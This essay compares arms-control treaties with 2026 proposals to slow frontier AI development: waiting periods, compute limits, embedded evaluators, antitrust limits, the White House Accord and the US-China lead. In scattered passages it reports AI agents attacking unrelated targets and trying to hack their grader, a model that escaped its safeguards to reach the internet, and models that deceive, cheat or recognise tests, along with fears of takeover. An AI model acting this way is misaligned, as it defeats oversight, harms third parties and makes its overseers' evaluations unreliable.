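The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable source of evidence. It grew out of President Nixon's unilateral decision in November 1969 to end the American programme to develop germ weapons. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, and that cheap germ weapons would mainly help poorer countries threaten the United States. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as its custodians.

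The Biological Weapons Convention allows members to keep germs for vaccines, medicine and defence, so whether a stock of germs violates it depends largely on the stock's purpose and size. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

Around the time the convention opened for signature, the Soviet government began to expand its own programme. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and drugs. At its height the programme, including the army's laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and tried to breed antibiotic-resistant strains. By American estimates, one factory in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

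In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States said in 1980 that it suspected the laboratory, but several American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Meselson could not lead a team to the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the release.

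Western governments learned the programme's scale in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. By then the programme had been violating the convention for more than fourteen years. The United States and Britain protested privately because they wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's cooperation on other matters. Soviet officials admitted foreign visitors to a few sites in 1991. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme and ordered it to end. Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the US government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme.

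### What the Soviet Union gained by cheating

As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme gave it no advantage over its rivals. The country could not frighten an enemy with weapons it denied having. Using them against the United States or Britain would have risked nuclear retaliation, and germs are slow, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own people. The programme killed dozens of Soviet citizens and took up the time of thousands of biologists.

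The United States gave up biological weapons and came to no harm, even though the Soviet Union secretly built more of them. But it kept its nuclear weapons, which Nixon's advisers had counted on for protection, and the two countries never fought the kind of war Soviet planners had prepared for. If they had, the Soviet anthrax might have mattered a great deal. The outcome is therefore weak evidence that a country can safely give up a powerful technology alone, and better evidence that it can safely give up one it has little use for.

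The lack of inspections also harmed trust in the countries that complied. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of one. An earlier visit would have removed one of the reasons the Soviet programme's staff gave for their work, though it might not have ended the programme.

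In 1995, negotiators began trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat but might expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive research. The first objection has some merit, because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. However, inspections may still make a large weapons programme harder to hide, even if they can't prove a violation.

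### What carries over to AI

The two treaties differ most in how easily violations can be detected. CFCs spread around the world, so foreign scientists can measure them without asking the producer's permission. Secretly training an advanced AI model releases nothing similar, and the data centre may look the same as one that only serves customers, much as Biopreparat's institutes looked like drug laboratories. The largest training runs are easier to find than a germ laboratory because they need enormous amounts of electricity and specialised chips. But the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a site too small to notice today may be large enough to matter in a few years.

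A violation is also easier to end when the government is not behind it. China could shut down illegal foam suppliers without giving up much, while the Soviet leadership would have had to reverse its own policy. An AI agreement would probably face both kinds of cheating. A government might willingly punish a small company that trained a forbidden model, but protect its leading company or a secret military project.

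A trade ban would work for AI only if countries would lose more by being excluded from trade than by restraining their AI development. In the five-country example, free riding was worth 3, so the ban could work only if trade with all four partners was worth more than 3. If a government believes that faster AI would bring it military superiority, or growth of 20% a year, few trade penalties would outweigh that. Members could threaten to withhold something an outsider needs to develop AI, such as advanced chips, or access to a market as valuable as Europe's. A country with its own chips and a large home market would have less to fear from such threats, just as China and India had less to fear from the CFC ban.

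A greater weakness in the comparison is that AI lacks a substitute. After the Montreal Protocol, people still had refrigerators, and most never noticed that the gas inside had changed. Armies that gave up biological weapons still had other weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology with thousands of uses, and no other product can replace it in all of them. Members of a treaty that slowed all AI development would wait for benefits that an outsider could have now. The Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries paid for new factory equipment, but no fund could easily make up for years of lost growth.

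An agreement on particular dangers would be closer to the ozone case. Companies could, for example, agree not to release models that help people make biological weapons, while continuing to sell models without that ability. Customers could use the safer models as substitutes and would lose little. Barrett still favours such narrow agreements for the climate, according to Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett*. They are easier to enforce than a general limit, but they would do little to slow AI-driven change.

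## The attempt of 2026 to slow the leading American AI companies together

The leading American AI companies spent much of 2026 discussing a general limit on how fast their most capable models improve. They had some of the advantages of the naval powers of 1921. Only a handful of companies were at the frontier, and most of their leaders said publicly that they would prefer a slower race. But American law restricts agreements between competing companies, whereas governments are free to sign treaties. By early December the companies had accepted audits and more oversight, but no common limit on speed.

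### From the employees' statement to the second essay

In the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees asked for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories, 1,171 of them at one count, included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

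Such a statement binds nobody, but it can change what companies expect of one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it to help establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. In the two-player stag hunt worked through earlier, a player should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than about 57% likely to do the same. A player with four rivals who decide independently, any one of whom can spoil the result by rushing, has to think each is about 87% likely to hold back, and companies can hardly build that much confidence in private.

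The attack on Hugging Face made the request more urgent. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had for months been training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and noticed only after the attack. In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei cited the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

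Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, agreed within hours, as the blogger Trent (2026) notes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft to the supporters and names Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, as a dissenter. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

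On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises about oversight. OpenAI discussed pacing proposals internally in October. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with a plan for legislation and a list of things Anthropic had already done. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Deadlines for the Accord followed in December.

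### What an embedded evaluator can check

Companies will not slow down for long if they have only each other's promises to rely on, and outsiders can see very little of how a company trains its models. As a first step towards addressing this, Amodei wants evaluators from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. A model may behave well in a test because it has learned to recognise tests, but an evaluator who can read the training records has a better chance of seeing what the developers rewarded.

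Anthropic has since brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. In November it published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which outsiders could hardly have discovered for themselves (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

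An evaluator with this access could easily confirm that a company has not begun a large training run, because such a run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and many employees know about it. Small experiments are harder to judge, because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. Each evaluator also sees only one company. For Google to slow down because OpenAI is slowing down, OpenAI's evaluators must be able to confirm the slowdown to Google without revealing trade secrets.

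Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom American regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors can call on the government's power to punish a bank, and METR has no such power over Anthropic. Even bank supervisors do not always get problems fixed. The Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed in 2023.

### A waiting period for new models

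*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law. Three would mainly give the government information about what the companies are doing. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit to tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two would slow the companies down directly. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the other, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, would tie greater capability to better safeguards.

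The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a new and significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. A 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds a year of models building better models, and a 90-day wait at most four. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would allow 26 rounds a year.

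The total delay is much shorter than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait. If each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did, researchers do as much work in a 60-day wait as they would have done in 40 days with the new model. The wait therefore delays them by 20 days. Over six generations, the total delay is 120 days with 60-day waits and 28 days with 14-day waits.

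Detailed models give similar figures. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how quickly AI might advance, and found that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by 126 days and 14-day waits by 37. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the project's own estimate that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He warns that both figures are very uncertain. They also generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

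That assumption points to a possible loophole. If the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company can advance in steps too small to count. A regulator would therefore need a good measure of capability. The AI Futures Project suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, plus some private tests that companies cannot train for. Parekh reports that Amodei also credits OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. At a perplexity of 8, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A low perplexity is hard to fake on texts the model has never seen, but a model can become much better at hacking or running experiments without predicting text any better.

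The rule also needs a boundary between research that improves capabilities and everything else. During the 14 days, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work. If the model speeds up a tool for monitoring experiments, the researchers who build the next model will probably benefit too.

Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait it wants the law to require of everyone. The difference roughly shows how much a company thinks it can risk doing alone.

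### Limits on computing power

The AI Futures Project would rather limit what companies do with their computing power. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four options for the US government. They worked out the options in less than a week and called them tentative.

| Option | Example of the rule | What somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|
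| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | That no training is going on |
| Minimum allocations | At least 70% to customers and 25% to safety work that companies publish | What each chip is doing |
| Limit on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which model did which work |
| Risk threshold | Companies cause less than 1% existential risk a month | How dangerous each company's work is |

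A pause is the simplest option to enforce, but Lifland and colleagues regard it as a stopgap. After the pause, the government would choose either the minimum allocations or the limit on research models. The example allocations leave at most 5% of a company's computing power for making models more capable. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety work, so auditors would not need to decide whether that work was really about safety. A company has little reason to disguise capability research as safety research if its rivals can read it.

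The risk threshold is the group's ideal. It would reward companies for choosing safer designs, even much less efficient ones, and would let them advance whenever they could show that it was safe. But nobody can yet measure existential risk to within a percentage point, and the example of 1% a month is not very strict, since it adds up to more than 11% a year.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how auditors could verify a company's compute allocation. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used, and how long it took. AI systems and human staff would classify each job as capability research or something else. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would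 check all this.

In their example, pacing cuts the share of a company's computing power used for capability research from 66% to 20% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. The company could earn more in the short run, at least if it has customers waiting, as OpenAI did after it released GPT-6 Astra. This makes it less of a problem that AI has no substitute comparable to the new refrigerants. Customers would wait longer for the next model, but they could use the present one much more.

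Dean and Larsen concede that basic auditing would not be enough to verify a slowdown. A company might run research on chips it rents elsewhere, or misclassify the research. With stronger measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reports using 15% for capability research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than it reported.

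Larsen and Dean (2026), in a summary of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by about a year. But a percentage limit weakens as companies buy more chips. A company that cut capability research from 66% to 15% of its computing power would be using as much for that research as before once its total reached 4.4 times its starting level. If the total doubled every year, that would take a little over two years.

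Amodei is open to limits on computing power but prefers his fifth principle, under which the government would block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Johnson reports that he prefers it because it would give companies an incentive to build safer technology. Lifland replies that the science of risk assessment is too weak for this, so officials would have to make decisions that companies would contest. Limits on computing power are cruder but easier to check, as limits on battleship tonnage were. In the next year or two, being easy to check probably matters more than giving companies perfect incentives, because a company with a lot to lose can dispute a risk assessment far more easily than a count of chips.

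### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause that Anthropic raised in June. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among competitors to postpone better products resembles a cartel, because customers lose the improvements that competition would have brought. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and the companies settled.

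A good motive may not be a legal defence. In the 1970s a national society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making much the same argument, though about a far greater danger.

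Sacks was right that companies could do something without the government. The law generally doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own, and companies may lobby together for legislation. But they can't promise one another how fast they will go without legal risk, and such promises are what would protect each company from the others. Amodei acknowledges in his first essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support.

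That support could take two forms. Congress could impose the same limit on every company, so that the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement. Or it could exempt certain agreements from antitrust law and let the companies write the limits themselves. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. That suspicion is reasonable, because companies that may lawfully discuss how fast to release products could easily start discussing prices or customers too. An exemption would be quicker to use than a new regulator, but it should cover only named safety measures, and officials should attend the talks.

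### The Accord and the bills in Congress

The White House Accord set no common limit for the companies and gave them no exemption. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei writes that the Accord also encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting, and that the government was considering whether to give the framework legal force.

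| | White House Accord | What pacing would require |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No reported limit | A common limit on training, research or computing power |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Continuous access, with results that rivals can trust |
| Power to stop a company | The company's own board | A regulator, or the other parties |
| Cost of breaking the promise | Bad publicity | A penalty larger than the gain from rushing |

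The Accord could still be a useful foundation. The auditors it brings into the companies could later check compliance with a limit, and the deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But a company could meet every deadline while improving its models as fast as it liked.

Amodei wants Congress to go further, and he wants any federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas. He also opposes weakening the companies' liability for harm they cause, even when they have complied with every rule. Mowshowitz criticises much else in the essay but agrees with him on both points.

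The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant of the bills before Congress. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described it in early December as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Two related proposals deal less directly with speed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a much stricter bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

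Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if the draft passed into law in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, they would begin in July 2028. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet might be 6 to 12 months away, or September 2027 at the latest. If he is right, these measures would start about ten months too late. The Act would also need the signature of a president who had recently chosen a voluntary accord instead. Congress could shorten the delay by starting with rules that need little preparation. Lifland and colleagues think the government could order a simple pause with almost no setup.

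### Objections from both sides

Some critics doubt that a leading company should design the limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. Trent writes that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". The charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules to keep competitors out.

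The charge fits some proposals better than others. Parekh reports that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small start-ups. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would slow the leader most, because a follower that is catching up does not advance it. A percentage limit on computing power would favour the richest companies, since 15% of a million chips is more than 15% of a hundred thousand. It would preserve the companies' ranking, much as the Washington treaty preserved that of the navies. Anthropic has an interest in any rule that binds its rivals, but its chief executive favours the less self-serving kind.

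Others think slowing down is unnecessary or harmful. Huang dissented from the start, and Parekh says that "Washington called it a hoax" soon afterwards. Anyone who thinks the danger is small will object to losing the benefits, and Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His first essay also contains an argument that could be used against him. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Somebody in 2029 might say the same about the models of 2026. He thinks current models are different because they already deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study that behaviour directly. This seems right for those faults, but lessons from today's models may not apply to far more capable ones.

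A third group thinks the proposals are far too weak. Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first plan to slowing from 90 km/h to about 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably require an agreement with China, whereas Amodei seems to expect much of the benefit to come from slowing down at home. Larsen and Dean say even their own proposal would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the extra year to set up something more durable.

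Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy, which Amodei calls a race to the top. Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that its safety practices attract employees and customers, and competitors copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. But he admits that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that its safety standard is still much too low. The evidence of 2026 partly supports both views. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators before any law required it, and the Accord then encouraged similar steps, but models across the industry kept improving faster.

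### What has slowed

Anthropic has made the most visible changes. It postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Besides abandoning GPT-6.1, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

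A six-week delay probably has little effect on capabilities. Lifland's group estimates that it sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, so the model they begin training in January will be better than the one they would have begun in November. The delay may matter more commercially, and Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The time also has some value for safety, since Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

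Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Some of the rise may have reflected relief, because rumours of an alarming breakthrough against encryption had circulated over the weekend and Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company can announce a short delay without frightening its shareholders.

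Release dates show little sign of a slower industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Meta released its most capable models in October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, when its predecessor had already been on sale about two months earlier. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic came at different times and for different reasons, and neither company made its delay conditional on the other's actions.

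METR's finding suggests that the underlying research has sped up. Amodei's two essays appeared 79 days apart. If AI's help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, the company made as much progress in that time as it would have made in about five months without that help. A six-week delay to one stage of training does not offset the extra progress.

Spending has not slowed either. Fortune reported from Anthropic's securities filing in November that the company had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Buying chips is compatible with pacing if the company uses them to serve customers. But the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, so Anthropic has to grow very quickly to pay for them. A six-week delay hardly affects that growth, but a delay of a year or two, which Amodei said would greatly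 reduce the risk, would be much harder to afford unless competitors also had to wait.

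## The United States and China: does slowing AI require a global agreement?

Congress could make every American AI company wait, but not Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. China is the only other country with companies close to the frontier, so the effect of an American slowdown depends largely on what those companies do. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies copy American ones. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, says the United States can't stop at all without losing its advantage. Many of the people who fear AI most think only an international agreement could provide enough time.

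### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also describes the American lead in research as a few months.

Test scores make the gap look smaller. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites the Stanford AI Index for 2026, which put the difference between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. It also quotes JPMorgan analysts who thought that two Chinese models released that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had come close to the American frontier while remaining free to download. But two models with nearly the same average score can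 differ a lot on the longest and hardest tasks. These comparisons also cover only released models. American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so their real lead is probably somewhat longer, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much.

The American lead in computing power is much larger, at about nine to one by Parrack's estimate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a head start of one to two years.

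Parrack thinks America's advantage in computing power makes pacing feasible. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. On these figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. The American company could match its rival's research speed with about 29% of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

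The United States could also run far more copies of its models. Suppose it has nine units of computing power and China has one, and China puts half of its unit into research. The United States could put the same amount into research and have 8.5 units left for its economy and army, 17 times what China would have left. China might pool its chips in a single project, which American companies would find harder to do. But if four American companies split the nine units equally, each would still have more than twice as much computing power as the Chinese project.

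### Spending the lead

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports and criticises a limit that Amodei, in his first essay, sets on how far democracies should slow down. Amodei argues that American companies can slow by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, but that if they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead. He expects the Chinese projects to take the loss-of-control risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If they got through safely, he thinks China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-directed drones.

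He had made a similar argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China. He said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and proposed using export controls to create a margin. With a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months of it on safety. The same fraction of a seven-month lead would be less than two months.

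This explains why Amodei's plan for slowing down includes measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He believes such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, Global Times, 2026). In May 2026 Anthropic had published two scenarios for 2028 along similar lines. The Decoder reports that in the better one, Congress closes the loopholes in export controls and the United States leads by 12 to 24 months. That would give American companies about 1.7 to 3.4 times as long for safety work as a seven-month lead would.

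Export controls are one reason Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute. The others include weaker domestic chips and less capital. But Brookings adds that Chinese companies have responded by making their models more efficient. Because this partly makes up for the missing chips, the controls will widen the American lead by less than the chip shortage alone would.

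Bauschard agrees that the United States should keep up with China but asks what it is supposed to lead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories, and neither advantage wins a war by itself. He also cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage. Japan's leaders reasoned somewhat like this in 1941, when they expected their navy to fall much further behind as the United States finished its new ships. A longer lead gives the United States more time for safety, but it may also give China a reason to act before that lead becomes decisive.

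The plan also depends on timing. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions Anthropic's assumption that the contest will be decided within about two years. If it takes twenty years instead, a lead of one or two years matters less, and China has time to build its own chip industry.

### If the follower depends on the leader

Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese companies would continue at full speed while American ones slowed down. Lifland and colleagues doubt this, because if American models were less capable, Chinese companies would learn less by distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They would also have worse algorithms and models to steal. *America First*, an essay on Substack, points out a tension in the usual American view. People who say that China progresses by copying American models often also say that if the United States slowed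 down, China would race past it.

If a follower's progress depends partly on the leader's, the leader can slow down for longer before losing its lead. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is six months ahead and halves its pace. A follower that continues at full pace gains half a month every month, so it catches up after 12 months. Now suppose that 60% of the follower's pace depends on the leader's. When the leader halves its pace, the follower loses half of that 60% and slows to 70% of its old pace. It then gains only 0.2 months every month and needs 30 months to catch up.

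More generally, let *L* be the lead in months, *p* the leader's new pace as a share of the old one, and *d* the share of the follower's pace that depends on the leader. The follower's new pace is 1 − *d*(1 − *p*), so the gap closes by (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) months every month, and the follower catches up after

*L* / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)) months.

During that time, the leader falls behind its original schedule by 1 − *p* months every month. Its total delay when the follower catches up is therefore *L* / (1 − *d*), whatever pace the leader chooses. A gentle slowdown lasts longer than a drastic one but produces the same total delay.

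| Share of follower's pace that depends on the leader | Months until it catches up, if the leader halves its pace | Total delay for the leader's progress, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 6 |
| 30% | 17 | 9 |
| 60% | 30 | 15 |
| 90% | 120 | 60 |

The top row shows Amodei's limit, where the delay equals the lead. He also wrote that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. With a six-month lead, the United States acting alone could delay by one year if half of China's pace depended on the American pace, and by two years if three-quarters did. A ten-year delay would require 95%.

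### How much does China copy?

Nobody has measured how much of each Chinese model derives from American ones. According to The Decoder, in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July Anthropic was saying Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls, so it has reasons to stress the copying. Even if its count is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models. *America First* says Kimi K3 clearly borrowed something from American models, but also credits Chinese researchers with techniques that American companies now use. The essay calls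 its own argument speculation and suggests measuring how much foreign models derive from American ones.

Parrack's figures allow a rough guess at how long American companies could delay before Chinese companies caught up. If American companies did research 1.9 times as fast and Chinese companies learned nothing from them, the gap should have grown steadily. Instead it has stayed within a fairly narrow range, so Chinese companies must be making up the difference. If they did so entirely by copying, copying would account for about 47% of their pace, and an American company with a six-month lead could delay its progress by about 11 months before they caught up. Better Chinese engineering may account for some of the difference, which would shorten the delay.

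The share would also change once the leader slowed down. Chinese engineers who now spend their time distilling American models could work on their own methods instead, and China's government could give them more money. But copying can only help a follower catch up, not overtake the leader. In the example, a follower that had caught up would have nothing left to copy and would slow to 0.4 of its old pace, while the leader moved at 0.5. It would stay level at best until it learned to do more of its own research.

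Better security would help the leader more than dependence does. If American companies could stop distillation and theft, the follower in the example would fall to 0.4 immediately, and a leader at half pace would pull further ahead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can take most of it overnight, and expects a slower pace to give companies time to secure their models. But companies probably can't stop all copying, since competitors can learn from published research and from the models they sell access to.

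### The case against any slowdown

Johnson said in September that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report cited by Qi. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) defends President Trump's similar instincts. David Sacks, who challenged the companies to slow down on their own, has also warned that heavy regulation could make the United States lose the race. In June 2025 he estimated that China was only three to six months behind.

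With a lead that short, mistakes are easy to make. If the US government planned to use up a seven-month lead but the real lead was four months, it would end up three months behind. It might not notice for some time, because China does not have to release its best model. A law that slows companies down may also outlast the lead that justified it, since agencies are slow to repeal their rules. And a lead of a few months might start to grow by itself once AI does most AI research.

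These are good reasons to be careful about a long unilateral slowdown, but they don't rule out a short one. The United States would still be ahead after using two months of a seven-month lead, or even of a four-month lead. Johnson was also objecting to a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. If the United States fell slightly behind in model quality, it would still have most of the world's AI chips and could speed up again. China could not use a better model very widely without the chips to run it.

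Moving fast can also cause setbacks. Parrack notes that OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this without slowing the country much overall. Bauschard also objects to the idea of winning the race, arguing that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and armies, Americans can't assume they will still control it.

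### How China sees the slowdown

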